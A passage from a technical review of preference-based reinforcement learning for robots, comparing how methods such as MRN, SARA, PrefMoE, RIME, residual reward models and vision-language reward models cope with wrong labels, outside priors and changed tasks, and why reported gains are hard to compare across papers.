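*Meta-Reward-Net* (MRN; Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2022), one of the methods in REED's comparisons, uses each label twice, once in the ordinary preference loss and once to test the Q-function learned from the predicted rewards. At the inner level, the Q-function and policy learn from these rewards as usual. At the outer level, every 1,000 to 10,000 steps depending on the task, MRN copies the Q-function, updates the copy once with the current rewards, and tests how well it predicts the teacher's choices. The test uses the Bradley–Terry formula, with the Q-values of each segment's first step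 in place of the summed rewards. MRN then calculates how a small change in the reward model would have changed the updated copy, and adjusts the reward model so that the copy would have predicted the labels better.

The extra test penalises rewards that fit the labels but lead to a Q-function that contradicts them. However, a Q-value depends on everything the current policy is expected to do after the first step, whereas the teacher judged only a short clip, perhaps from an older policy. In ten runs per task, MRN clearly outperformed PEBBLE and SURF with small budgets, such as 100 labels on Walker and Cheetah. The methods' results converged as budgets grew to 2,000 labels on Walker and Door Open. MRN's Q-values were only slightly more accurate than PEBBLE's, with a mean squared error of 0.10 against 0.12 on Walker and 0.48 against 0.52 on Door Open. A wrong label would distort both levels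 of training, and Liu and colleagues list dependence on label quality as a limitation.

### How often human labels disagree with the true reward

B-Pref's mistake teacher flips 10% of labels, but human labels can contradict the simulator's reward far more often. Yang and colleagues found that human labels did so in 60% of cases in one dataset and 55% in another, both of a robot hand manipulating a pen.

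A teacher who chose at random would contradict the true reward about half the time. Error rates above 50% suggest that people were judging something other than what the simulator rewards, although a small excess could be chance. Either way, these "errors" are not occasional slips by a teacher who otherwise follows the true reward. When Yang and colleagues added artificial errors to preferences on Quadruped, their method's advantage over a competitor shrank as the error rate approached 50%. They say this is why the method's results with human labels on the pen tasks were less impressive.

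### SARA: similarity to preferred behaviour

Rajaram and colleagues' method, SARA, drops the individual comparisons and asks what the preferred segments have in common:

1. It puts the winner of each labelled pair into a preferred set and the loser into a non-preferred set. Both segments of a tie go into both sets.
2. A transformer turns each segment into an encoding.
3. SARA splits each set at random into two subsets, and a second transformer combines each subset into a single encoding. The split changes in every round of training.
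4. A contrastive loss pulls the encodings of the two preferred subsets together, does the same for the non-preferred subsets, and pushes the two kinds apart.
5. After training, SARA encodes the whole preferred set as one list of numbers, z*. The reward at time t is the cosine similarity between z* and the encoding of the behaviour up to t.

A simplified example shows why a few wrong labels need not matter. Suppose good segments have an encoding of 1, bad ones have −1, and the second transformer takes a plain average. If every pair contains one good and one bad segment and 20% of the labels are wrong, the preferred set averages 0.6 and the non-preferred set −0.6, so the preferred set still scores higher. At 40% the averages are only 0.2 and −0.2, and at 50% both are 0. The real transformer can also learn to give less weight to segments that do not resemble the rest of their set.

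Splitting the pairs into a preferred and a non-preferred set discards the information about which segments were compared with each other. If one pair has true rewards of 9 and 8 and another has 2 and 1, the 2 goes into the preferred set and the 8 into the non-preferred set. Such errors average out only if good segments win most of their comparisons. The learned reward is also highest for behaviour that resembles the preferred recordings, so behaviour better than any of them may not receive a higher reward.

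Rajaram and colleagues tested SARA on six sets of D4RL recordings with 100 to 500 preference pairs each, and flipped some of the labels at random. They compared it with Preference Transformer, with a version that ignores up to 30% of the labels in each batch, choosing those with the highest loss, and with DPPO, which learns a policy without a reward model. Normalised scores, averaged over the six tasks with eight runs each, were:

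| Labels flipped | Preference Transformer | With high-loss labels ignored | DPPO | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.8 | 75.4 | 69.5 | 77.8 |
| 10% | 77.0 | 73.5 | 68.2 | 78.0 |
| 20% | 67.0 | 71.3 | 55.3 | 77.7 |
| 40% | 61.2 | 64.4 | 51.7 | 70.7 |

With up to 10% of the labels flipped, SARA was only one point ahead of Preference Transformer. At 20%, it was nearly 11 points ahead, because Preference Transformer's score had dropped while SARA's had hardly changed. Ignoring high-loss labels raised Preference Transformer's score at 20% and 40% but lowered it when few or no labels were flipped.

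Rajaram and colleagues report that SARA's advantage over each competitor is statistically significant (p < 0.01). Their test treats the 24 combinations of task and error rate as independent, although each task appears four times, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest. Individual results were also erratic. On one set of Hopper recordings, Preference Transformer scored 74 with no flipped labels, 86 with 10% flipped and 50 with 20% flipped.

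SARA's rewards correlated better with the true reward than either version of Preference Transformer's did in all 24 combinations, but this often made little difference to the policy. On a Walker dataset with 20% of the labels flipped, the correlation was 0.81 for SARA and 0.11 for Preference Transformer, yet both policies scored about 109. Half of the recordings in this dataset came from an expert. Offline algorithms keep the policy close to recorded behaviour, so a policy trained on good recordings can score well even with a poor reward. An agent that explored freely would have more opportunity to exploit the reward's errors.

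To test the set-level encoding, Rajaram and colleagues trained a similar encoder on individual segments and fitted a Bradley–Terry reward on top. With 20% of the labels flipped, this control scored 64 compared with SARA's 83 on Hopper recordings of mixed quality, and 57 compared with 76 on similar Walker recordings. The two methods scored almost the same on the two datasets with expert recordings. The control changed both the encoding and the way of computing rewards, so the comparison does not show which made SARA robust.

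### PrefMoE: several reward experts

Two people may want different things, which random label flips do not capture. For example, one may prefer a robot that runs fast and another a robot that runs smoothly. PrefMoE (Yuan et al., 2026) combines four reward networks, called experts, so that each can specialise.

Shared transformers first process the states and actions of a segment. A small network, the router, then gives each expert a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to 1. The reward at each step is the weighted sum

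r̂ₜ = g₁r̂ₜ¹ + g₂r̂ₜ² + g₃r̂ₜ³ + g₄r̂ₜ⁴,

where gₖ is the weight of expert k and r̂ₜᵏ is its predicted reward. If only two experts have any weight, say 0.7 and 0.3, and they predict 0.5 and −0.2, the reward is 0.29. The ordinary preference loss trains the whole system. A small penalty discourages unequal average weights, because without it the router came to rely on a single expert within 1,000 rounds of training.

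PrefMoE's router receives the behaviour as input, but not the identity of the person who labelled it. If two people give opposite answers on the same pair, the model has to make the same prediction for both, and their labels together push the predicted probability towards 0.5. The experts can therefore specialise in kinds of behaviour, such as stumbling or steady running, but not in the tastes of particular people. PrefMoE may still help if people disagree mainly about certain kinds of behaviour.

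Yuan and colleagues trained on fixed recordings with human labels. The labels came from 100 people for locomotion and mazes, and from 10 for Meta-World. They compared PrefMoE with an ordinary reward model, an offline version of RIME, and PrefMMT, which has the same design as PrefMoE but only one expert. RIME, which Cheng and colleagues introduced in 2024, filters out labels that are implausible under its reward model.

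| Tasks | Ordinary reward model | RIME, offline | PrefMMT | PrefMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (6) | 60.7 | 67.3 | 77.4 | 83.5 |
| Mazes (2) | 25.6 | 30.8 | 48.6 | 55.0 |
| Meta-World (5) | 62.7 | 62.5 | 73.4 | 74.6 |

The paper gives PrefMoE's locomotion average as 84.3, but the six task scores average 83.5. Most of the improvement over the ordinary reward model came from processing whole sequences, which PrefMMT also does. Using four experts instead of one added about six points on locomotion and on the mazes, but only one point on Meta-World. Four experts also have more parameters than one, and no experiment compared them with a single larger expert.

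Varying the number of annotators provides better evidence that disagreement matters. With labels from 10 people, PrefMoE and PrefMMT performed about equally well on locomotion. As the number of annotators grew to 100 and the number of labels stayed the same, PrefMMT's score fell while PrefMoE's stayed almost level.

When Yuan and colleagues flipped a further 30% of the locomotion labels at random, PrefMoE kept 88% of its score, compared with 74% for PrefMMT. RIME had been ten points behind PrefMMT before that, but now overtook it, by 59.8 to 57.0. On Meta-World without added errors, RIME did worse than the ordinary reward model on three of the five tasks. Yuan and colleagues think that its filter removed correct labels on ambiguous pairs. They make the same argument about the three locomotion datasets with expert recordings, but RIME scored higher than the ordinary model on all of them, sometimes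 only slightly.

### Errors that follow a pattern

RIME's filter measures the KL divergence between each label and the reward model's prediction. For a clear preference, this is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the teacher's choice. RIME keeps labels with low divergence, ignores those above a threshold that changes during training, and reverses those with very high divergence. Yuan and colleagues' version reverses a label when p is below 0.001.

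This filter works for random errors because most labels on similar pairs are correct, so the model learns the right preference and a wrong label has a high divergence from its prediction. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9, a correct label has a divergence of 0.11 and a wrong one 2.30. At a probability of 0.55, the figures are 0.60 and 0.80, which are too close for any threshold to separate reliably. The filter will therefore miss many of a teacher's errors if they fall mostly on pairs where the model is this uncertain.

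Consistent errors are worse still. If a teacher always misjudges clips with violent movements, the labels on similar pairs are wrong in the same way, and the reward model learns the mistaken rule. The wrong labels then look plausible and the occasional correct one looks like an error, so the filter may discard or reverse the labels that could have corrected the model.

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested RIME with errors that depend on what the segments contain. B-Pref's noisy teacher already errs mostly on close calls, as measured by the true reward. The new teachers go wrong on other kinds of pairs as well. The table gives their returns on Cheetah with 1,000 labels, of which 40% were wrong, averaged over five runs:

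| Type of error | Which pairs the teacher gets wrong | RIME | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Any pair, at random | 309 | 234 |
| Distance | Segments with similar states and actions | 270 | 231 |
| Encoded distance | Segments that a neural network encodes similarly | 212 | 239 |
| Magnitude | Segments that differ in the size of the joint torques | 114 | 135 |
| Margin | Segments with nearly equal predicted rewards | 2 | 188 |
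| Distance and margin | Pairs that score highly on both measures | 0.04 | 280 |
| Encoded distance and margin | Pairs that score highly on both measures | 251 | 344 |
| Magnitude and margin | Pairs that score highly on both measures | 79 | 56 |

PEBBLE has no mechanism for handling wrong labels, yet it did better than RIME with five of the seven patterned types of error. Its advantage was clearest with the combination of distance and margin, where RIME learned nothing in any run. PEBBLE also led with this combination at every lower error rate, for example by 514 to 295 when 30% of the labels were wrong.

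Li and colleagues conclude that methods without noise handling can outperform RIME in most settings, but they compared RIME with the best of three other methods in each setting. PEBBLE by itself outperformed RIME in most settings only on Cheetah. Across four error rates for each of the seven patterned types, PEBBLE had the higher average return in 18 of 28 settings on Cheetah, 8 on Walker and 4 on Quadruped. On Meta-World, it beat RIME in several settings on Hammer, but rarely on Button Press or Sweep Into. Many of the differences are small compared with the spread between five runs.

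Patterned errors were not always more harmful than random ones. When 10% of the labels were wrong, RIME did worse with patterned errors than with random ones in 20 of 24 comparisons, but when 20% were wrong, it did worse in only 11. These counts include an adversarial teacher that knew the correct answers and chose errors likely to pass RIME's filter. Even this teacher did less damage on Walker than random errors. Li and colleagues also tried several balances between magnitude and margin and chose one separately for each task and error rate, so the results for that combination may exaggerate the typical harm.

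Labelling errors on pairs of similar segments often matter little because the segments' true rewards are usually similar too. In one example, a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, supplied the preference labels for Cart Pole, a task in which a cart balances a pole. This model, the smallest tested, mislabelled 46% of the pairs, mostly ones with nearly identical images. The agent still reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of labels was wrong at random. On a harder task, in which a robot arm moves a football into a goal, vision-language models mislabelled 30% to 46% of the pairs and no agent succeeded. In one failure, the model did not detect that the ball was already in the goal.

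The experiments also test SURF with wrong labels, which its developers had not done. On Cheetah, SURF scored lower than PEBBLE with every type of error at rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. With 10% random errors, for example, SURF scored 396 and PEBBLE scored 635. Li and colleagues suggest that SURF's pseudo-labels spread the teacher's mistakes to unlabelled pairs, which would be the confirmation bias described earlier.

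If the pattern of errors is known, a simpler filter can work better than RIME's. On Walker, Li and colleagues simulated a teacher who confuses similar segments, then gave less weight to labels on similar pairs or ignored them. When they also knew what share of the labels was wrong, the filter consistently beat RIME. Without this information, they trained only on the half of the pairs least likely to be mislabelled, which helped at error rates of 30% and 40%. Both versions require knowing what kind of mistake the teacher makes, which is rarely possible with a new group of people. They also remove correct labels on similar pairs, which the reward model needs to learn fine distinctions.

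## Starting from other rewards, tasks and pretrained models

Information about what a task requires can come from sources other than preference labels for that task. An engineer may be able to write a rough reward, people may have compared clips from an earlier task, and a model pretrained on videos may recognise progress towards a goal. Any of these can replace some of the labels. If the outside information is misleading, however, the remaining labels are needed to correct it as well as to specify the task.

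### A prior reward plus a correction

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, start from a reward that exists before training and add a correction learned from preferences:

r̂(s, a) = r⁰(s, a) + r′(s, a, r⁰(s, a)).

The prior reward r⁰ stays fixed. The correction r′ is a neural network that takes the state, the action and the value of the prior as input, and outputs a value between −1 and 1. The algorithm fits the sum r⁰ + r′ to the labels with the usual preference loss. The rest of the algorithm is the same as PEBBLE, except that it omits the exploration phase because the prior already gives a new policy a reward to optimise.

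The researchers tested three kinds of prior:

- **Hand-written:** On manipulation tasks, this reward rises as the robot's hand approaches the object and the object approaches the goal. On walking tasks, it rewards only an upright torso.
- **Language:** GPT-5 wrote a reward program from a description of the task and the simulator's code, without seeing the benchmark's own reward.
- **Imitation:** Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that separates expert behaviour from the agent's own. The expert was a policy trained on the true reward, so this prior assumes that something can already do the task.

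On Button Press, Cao and colleagues reached a 100% success rate by using the imitation reward as a fixed prior. They also tried training a reward model on demonstrations and then fine-tuning the same network on preferences, but its gradients dropped almost to zero when the loss function changed, and the success rate levelled off at 20%.

### Overturning a wrong prior

Suppose the true reward is 1 in state A and 0 in state B, but the prior favours B. The teacher compares two one-step segments, one in each state, and prefers A.

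| | State A | State B | A minus B | Predicted probability that the teacher prefers A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior alone | −0.3 | 0.3 | −0.6 | 0.35 |
| Correction | 0.8 | −0.8 | 1.6 | |
| Prior plus correction | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.73 |

With no correction, the preference loss is 1.04. Training reduces it by raising the correction in A and lowering it in B. Corrections of 0.3 and −0.3 would only produce a tie, so the two must differ by more than 0.6 before the policy will choose A. With the values in the table, the loss is 0.31.

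The limit on the correction also means that it cannot fix a prior that is too far wrong. If the prior were −1.5 in A and 1.5 in B, the largest possible corrections would leave −0.5 and 0.5, and the policy would still choose B however many labels the teacher gave. According to the paper's appendix, the method guards against this by dividing the prior by its standard deviation whenever the standard deviation exceeds 1. This makes most values small enough to correct, but an unusually large error could still be too big to overturn.

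The label also provides no direct information about a third state. If the prior is wrong there too, the correction depends on how the network generalises from A and B.

### Results with good and poor priors

Six of the eight simulated tasks used position or similar readings as inputs: Button Press, Sweep Into, Door Open, Door Unlock, and the walking tasks Walker and Quadruped. The other two were Button Press and Sweep Into with camera images. A scripted teacher provided the labels, which ranged in number from 500 on Walker to 10,000 on Sweep Into. Cao and colleagues report that all the priors improved on PEBBLE over ten runs per task. Their learning curves show the average of the middle half of the runs, which can hide a few complete failures.

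The priors were not good enough to replace the labels. On Door Unlock and Button Press, policies trained only on a prior succeeded at most 60% of the time. In the image tasks, where the priors could not use the object's current position, policies trained on the hand-written or language prior alone almost never succeeded.

GPT-5's reward for Walker is a sensible-looking prior that can mislead. It adds up to 1 point for walking speed and up to 1 point for posture, so a robot that stands still gets half the maximum. The true reward multiplies posture by a speed term, so standing still gets only a sixth of the maximum. The correction has to remove some of the reward for standing before the robot can learn to walk. On the walking tasks, learning was slower with this prior than with the hand-written one, although the language prior had worked best on manipulation with position readings.

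Cao and colleagues also reversed the sign of the hand-written prior. On Button Press, the method still reached 100% success, while a policy trained on the reversed prior alone learned nothing useful. On Door Unlock, the method learned more slowly than PEBBLE. This test is easier than it sounds, because a reversed prior contains the same information as the original. The correction network receives the prior's value and can learn to reverse it everywhere. Doing so would not fix a prior that is right in some states and wrong in others.

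A good prior also helped when labels were wrong. The success rates on Button Press were:

| Labels | No prior | Hand-written prior | Language prior | Imitation prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-Pref's noisy teacher | 71.8% | 98.5% | 94.9% | 86.6% |
| 10% flipped at random | 16.0% | 98.8% | 91.3% | 46.5% |
| 15% flipped at random | 2.3% | 46.0% | 48.7% | 28.8% |

The first row builds on PEBBLE, while the other two build on MRN and use longer training, so only comparisons within a row are fair. The sharp fall between 10% and 15% wrong labels suggests that a prior delays the damage more than it prevents it.

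In a test on Window Open using 400 labels from five volunteers, the method with a simple hand-to-object prior learned faster than PEBBLE. To help with close decisions, the screen showed each segment's true total reward, which people would not have in a real application.

The researchers trained policies in simulation with scripted labels, then ran them on a Franka robot arm. After 800,000 simulated steps, the method succeeded in 95% of attempts at picking up a cube and moving it to a goal, while PEBBLE succeeded in none. On a pushing task, the method succeeded in 95% of attempts and PEBBLE in 90%. All learning took place in simulation, so the reward model scored only simulated behaviour.

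### Preferences from earlier tasks

Hejna and Sadigh's few-shot preference learning pretrains a reward model on preferences from many earlier tasks. It uses meta-learning, which trains a network to adapt to a new task from a little data. The teacher then labels some pairs on the new task. Liu, Du and colleagues (2024) point out in *PEARL* that the pretraining took 1.5 million labels, which is 300 times the 5,000 that Cao and colleagues used on Button Press. The approach therefore makes sense only if the labels already exist or many new tasks can use the same pretrained model.

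Liu and colleagues' own method, Cross-task Preference Alignment, needs only four labelled clips from one earlier task. It uses optimal transport, as VOTP does, but VOTP compares clips directly. Clips from different tasks may not even have the same kind of state, so this method compares the distances between clips within each task. It chooses matching weights T that minimise

Σ |d(xᵢ, xₖ) − d(yⱼ, yₗ)|² Tᵢⱼ Tₖₗ,

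where x denotes clips from the earlier task, y clips from the new one, and d the distance between two clips from the same task. The label for a new pair is then an average of the old labels, weighted by how well the pairs match, and rounded to a clear preference.

Suppose the earlier task has two successful clips at distance 1 from each other and two random clips at distance 3. In the new task, clips P and Q are 1.2 apart and clips R and S are 2.8 apart. In each task, clips from different pairs are 5 apart. Matching P and Q with the successful clips, and R and S with the random ones, gives a squared difference in distance of 0.04 for each pair. The reverse matching gives 3.24 for each pair. The method therefore ranks P and Q above R and S.

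This works if, in both tasks, successful clips resemble one another more than random clips do. If successes in the new task vary widely while failures all look alike, the method matches the clips the wrong way round and reverses the labels. In the experiments, 63% to 87% of the transferred labels were correct, depending on the tasks.

To tolerate the errors, Liu and colleagues' reward model predicts a normal distribution for each reward instead of a single number. It minimises the preference loss on the means, plus a small share of the loss on rewards drawn from the distributions. Left alone, training would shrink the variances towards zero to reduce this extra loss, so a penalty keeps them above a set level. The random draws probably make it harder for the network to fit each wrong label exactly. Average success rates over eight pairs of Meta-World tasks, with five runs each, were:

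| Labels for the new task | Reward model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| From the true reward | Preference Transformer | 91.7% |
| Transferred by direct similarity | Preference Transformer | 38.1% |
| Transferred by optimal transport | Preference Transformer | 76.5% |
| Transferred by optimal transport | With reward distributions | 84.0% |

Liu and colleagues call this zero-shot because the reward model uses no labels from the new task. But the policies learned from fixed recordings, which the researchers made by running PEBBLE on the new task with 2,000 to 8,000 scripted labels. A user without labels might not have recordings of such behaviour. As with SARA, good recordings can also make up for a poor reward.

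The tasks were closely related. Liu and colleagues transferred preferences from Meta-World's Button Press or Faucet Close to its Window Open, Door Close, Drawer Open and Sweep Into tasks, which all use the same robot arm and actions. They also tested two pairs from Robomimic, another collection of manipulation tasks. To estimate how different the tasks were, they encoded each with a neural network and measured the distance between the encodings. The distances were 2.2 to 2.7 for the Meta-World pairs and 3.4 to 3.8 for the Robomimic pairs. Label accuracy tended to fall as the distance grew, and they calculated a correlation of −0.67. However, they trained a separate encoder for each task, so the distances are only a rough guide. They also say that the method does worse when tasks differ greatly, as D4RL's locomotion tasks do.

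### Judgements from vision-language models

A vision-language model can score a robot's behaviour from images and a written instruction, with no labels from the user. In *Large Reward Models* (2026), Wu, Yuan and colleagues trained three such models from Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, on videos from 24 sources. One estimates progress from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, one judges which of two frames is closer to the goal, and one decides whether the task is complete. The training labels are based only on when frames occur, so a later frame in a successful video counts as further progress.

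Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *RoboStep*, object that such labels tie progress to elapsed time and teach a model little about stalling or undoing earlier work. Other systems therefore add failures:

| System | Source of its judgements | Human input to the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Large Reward Models | Order of frames in successful videos | None |
| Robometer | Comparisons built automatically, such as a success with a failure or a video with its rewound copy | Progress scores in some of the datasets |
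| RoboReward | Progress scores, shortened videos, and mismatched instructions written by language models | Progress scores for one of its two data sources |
| RoboStep | Rewards written by GPT-5.5, with another model checking each step of the task | None |

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) and the other systems in the table do not rely on people comparing clips. Their "preferences" are assumptions about which video should be better, so they cannot show that a particular user prefers a slower or gentler movement.

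The absolute scores can be poor. On held-out videos, the progress estimates from Wu and colleagues' model were off by 0.30 on average, compared with 0.38 for Qwen3-VL before the extra training. If the eleven possible values were equally common, always answering 0.5 would give an average error of 0.27. The model was better at ranking, which matters more for training a policy. On simulated attempts by the starting policy, it put 80% of pairs in the right order.

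Wu and colleagues also used the progress model to select recordings from real robots. For each of four tasks, they collected 60 attempts, discarded those with low scores, and trained the policy to imitate the rest. The success rate rose from 47% to 62% on opening a drawer and from 8% to 88% on pulling a tissue from a box. When the original Qwen3-VL scored the attempts instead, the success rate fell to 18% on the drawer but reached 95% on the tissue. The experiment did not compare these results with training on attempts selected by a person, so it does not show how much a better judge would have raised the success rate.

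### New policies, new tasks and new scenes

REED's reuse test changed the policy but kept the task and the simulated physics. RoboReward's benchmark changes the task, since its test data shares no task descriptions with the training data. On 2,831 recordings of real robots, each checked by a person, RoboReward's scores were off by an average of 0.67 on a scale of 1 to 5. GPT-5 mini was off by 0.69, and the network used for RoboReward was off by 0.89 before the extra training.

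RoboReward's error varies widely around that average, depending on the robot and scene. It was 1.39 on recordings of one two-armed robot. When the researchers left out the artificial failures, a smaller version's error rose from 0.85 to 1.45 on the whole benchmark. It stayed at about 0.80 on RoboArena, which contains real failures from one type of robot, so testing on that type alone would not have revealed the problem.

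RoboReward could also guide learning on two real tasks it had not seen in training. Success rates in 20 attempts were:

| Reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Policy before reinforcement learning | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| A person judging each attempt | 75% | 90% |

Robometer's main test changes the scene and often the robot. Its 976 recordings come from three institutions and include six kinds of robot or hand, three of which are absent from the training data. Liang and colleagues measured how well each model ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Robometer scored 0.64 and the better version of RoboReward 0.50. Training Robometer on progress alone gave 0.31, adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised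 it to 0.64. The comparisons therefore contributed a good deal to generalisation, although they were generated automatically, without a human teacher.

Reinforcement learning with Robometer raised a pretrained policy's success rate on a real robot arm from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% for RoboReward. RoboReward often gave its top score when the robot had picked up the wrong object.

A reward that can rank attempts in new scenes may still fail to train a policy from scratch. Wu and colleagues refined a policy that already succeeded 55.6% of the time on tasks from ManiSkill. Zhang and colleagues trained policies from scratch on 75 simulated tasks, 19 of them from ManiSkill. Both tests included TOPReward, which uses the probability a vision-language model assigns to the task being complete.

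| Reward | ManiSkill, refining a policy | ManiSkill, from scratch | All 75 tasks, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large Reward Models, progress | 58.9% | 1.8% | 6.5% |
| Robometer | 57.4% | 1.1% | 4.4% |
| RoboReward | 53.4% | 5.9% | 8.1% |
| TOPReward | 51.1% | 0.7% | 4.5% |
| Success signal only | Not tested | 3.2% | 8.8% |
| Simulator's own reward | 60.7% | 31.0% | 67.0% |

When policies were trained from scratch, all four visual rewards had a lower overall average than a plain success signal. A fifth visual reward, SOLE-R1, reached 11.8%. An untrained policy behaves unlike the robots in most videos, so the models have to score behaviour that is far from their training data. In the refinement test, the gain over the starting policy was small, and Wu and colleagues trained only one policy with each reward, so the order of the top two could easily change.

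RoboStep reached 49.0% on the 75 tasks. The comparison favours it because its rewards use exact positions from the simulator, while the competing methods use only images. RoboStep uses its vision-language model for the narrower purpose of checking whether the current step is finished.

Zhang and colleagues added artificial errors to the step checks on Meta-World and found that accepting unfinished steps did more harm than rejecting finished ones. The success rate fell from 94% to 66% when the checker rejected 30% of finished steps, and to 22% when it accepted 30% of unfinished ones. After a wrong rejection the robot can try the step again, but after a wrong acceptance it is rewarded for the failure and moves on to the next step.

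A reward can also fail on a familiar task when the scene looks different. Xu and colleagues argue that models trained on large sets of robot demonstrations overfit to how scenes look, which could explain why ReWiND failed with new boxes in the FLORA tests.

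## How far the reported gains can be compared

Most researchers report a gain over PEBBLE, but PEBBLE's own score differs between papers, and so does its rank among the baselines. Metcalf and colleagues, who developed REED, and Bai and colleagues, who developed STAR, both ran PEBBLE, SURF and MRN with an error-free scripted teacher. Their average normalised scores were:

| Baseline | In the REED paper (2023) | In the STAR paper (2025) |
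|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| SURF | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| MRN | 0.57 | 0.70 |

SURF leads PEBBLE by 0.09 in the REED paper but trails it by 0.10 in the STAR paper. MRN's score of 0.57 in the REED paper is probably too high, because the paper's appendix suggests that the main table swaps two Quadruped entries. With those entries switched back, MRN would average 0.52 and rank below SURF.

### Why the baselines change places

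Both papers cover Walker, Quadruped, Cheetah, Button Press and Sweep Into, and Bai and colleagues (STAR) added Window Open. The label budgets differ far more than the tasks. Metcalf and colleagues (REED) averaged over budgets of 50 and 500 labels for locomotion, and 2,500 and 10,000 for manipulation. Bai and colleagues used one budget per task: 100 labels for Cheetah, Button Press and Window Open, 200 for Walker, 1,000 for Quadruped and 4,000 for Sweep Into. On Button Press, even REED's smaller budget of 2,500 labels is 25 times STAR's. PEBBLE averages between 0.35 and 0.37 on manipulation in both papers, so similar scores can come from very different conditions.

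The scoring differs too. Both papers divide by SAC's score, but the REED paper averages the ratio over all of training, while the STAR paper apparently calculates it at the end. REED's appendix includes PEBBLE at the same budgets as STAR on the three locomotion tasks, with scores of 0.40 on Cheetah, 0.52 on Walker and 0.86 on Quadruped. These average 0.59, compared with 0.70 in the STAR paper. The difference in scoring could explain this gap, since policies usually perform best late in training.

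It does not readily explain SURF's fall. In the REED paper, SURF beat PEBBLE in nine of the ten combinations of task and label budget, losing only on Cheetah with 500 labels. The spread over ten runs implies an uncertainty of about 0.03 in the average difference, so SURF's lead in that paper is unlikely to be due to chance. Bai and colleagues used five runs and give no spread for their averages.

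Training settings are a more plausible cause. Metcalf and colleagues kept the settings published for each method, while Bai and colleagues gave all methods the same network architecture and shared settings. Bai and colleagues list a "reward update" setting of 200 for PEBBLE and STAR but give no value for SURF. SURF's developers set it to 1,000 in their published command for Walker. If Bai and colleagues also used 200 for SURF, its reward model may have trained for less time than its developers intended.

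STAR's overall gain of 34.8% over MRN also depends on the mix of tasks. The gain was 13% on locomotion and 63% on manipulation, so a benchmark with a larger share of locomotion tasks would have shown a smaller overall gain.

### The main studies side by side

| Study | Input | Tasks | Labels per run | Teacher | Runs | Score | Test of the reward model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues (SURF) | Joint readings; images on three tasks | 3 locomotion, 6 manipulation | 100–1,000; 400–10,000 | Oracle | 5 | Return or success | Not in the main comparisons |
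| Tien and colleagues | Positions, joint readings and forces | 3 robot-arm tasks | Up to 52,326 | Oracle and four imperfect teachers | 3 | Return and success | Accuracy, distance from the true reward, new policies |
| Verma and Kambhampati | Images | Mountain Car, Quadruped, Sweep Into | 1,000; 10,000 on Sweep Into | Oracle | Not given | Learning curves | None in altered scenes |
| Metcalf and colleagues (REED) | Joint readings and images | 3 locomotion, 2 manipulation; 4 more from images | 50–2,000; 2,500–20,000 | Six B-Pref teachers | 10 | Ratio to SAC, averaged over training | New policies on three locomotion tasks |
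| Muslimani and colleagues (R2N) | Joint readings plus noise | 5 from the Control Suite | 400–10,000 | Oracle | 14 | Final return | Which inputs it kept |
| Bai and colleagues (STAR, online) | Joint readings | 3 locomotion, 3 manipulation | 100–1,000; 100–4,000 | Oracle | 5 | Ratio to SAC | Plots against the true reward on two tasks |
| Cao and colleagues | Position readings; images on two tasks | 2 locomotion, 4 manipulation | 500–10,000 | Mostly oracle; five volunteers on one task | 10 | Return or success, middle half of runs | None; only the policies moved to a real arm |
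| *ResponseRank* | State readings | 3 locomotion, motorway merge | 5,000 | True reward, with preference strength | 5 | Return | Accuracy on 1,000 pairs, new policies |
| *UBP2* | Joint readings; images on two tasks | 10 manipulation, 2 locomotion from images | 500–10,000 for manipulation | Oracle | 10–15 for manipulation | Success averaged over training, middle half of runs | None |

Only three of these studies trained new policies on a finished reward model, and none of the three then changed the environment.

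The ratio of a method's return to that of a policy trained on the true reward can mislead because the reference policy varies, and a method can score close to 1 by matching a weak one. On Walker with 500 labels, REED's appendix gives the updated 2017 algorithm 0.95 and PEBBLE 0.74, yet Metcalf and colleagues left the 2017 algorithm out of their image experiments because it had performed poorly with joint readings. Its ratio was probably high because they divided its return by that of PPO, the policy-learning algorithm it uses, which learns more slowly than SAC.

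A ratio of 1 does not mean that the robot always succeeds. STAR's average ratio on manipulation was 1.000, but its success rates in a separate table were 65% on Window Open and 81% on Sweep Into.

Averaging only the middle half of the runs, as Lee and colleagues also did in B-Pref, limits the influence of unusual runs, but it can hide complete failures. If eight of ten runs succeed completely and two fail completely, the ordinary average is 80% and the middle-half average is 100%. A study should report complete failures separately because they affect whether a reward model can be trusted.

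The amount of behaviour each preference label covers differs between papers. Bai and colleagues showed the teacher 50-step segments in STAR. REED's settings list 50 steps for locomotion and 25 for manipulation, and *UBP2* uses 10. Each label compares two segments, so it covers 100 steps in STAR but only 20 in *UBP2*. Shorter segments take less time to watch, but they may not show whether the robot is making progress.

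### Locomotion and manipulation

The REED experiments used at most 2,000 labels on locomotion tasks and at least 2,500 on manipulation tasks, so a claim that a method "helps more on locomotion" compares tasks at different points on their learning curves. PEBBLE on Walker already reaches 0.85 with 1,000 labels, which leaves far less room for improvement than with 50.

Successive observations in Meta-World's manipulation tasks are very similar, so the reward model also has less contrast to learn from than in locomotion, where walking and falling differ at almost every step. Much of a manipulation segment may show the arm approaching an object, and success and failure may differ by only a few centimetres at the end.

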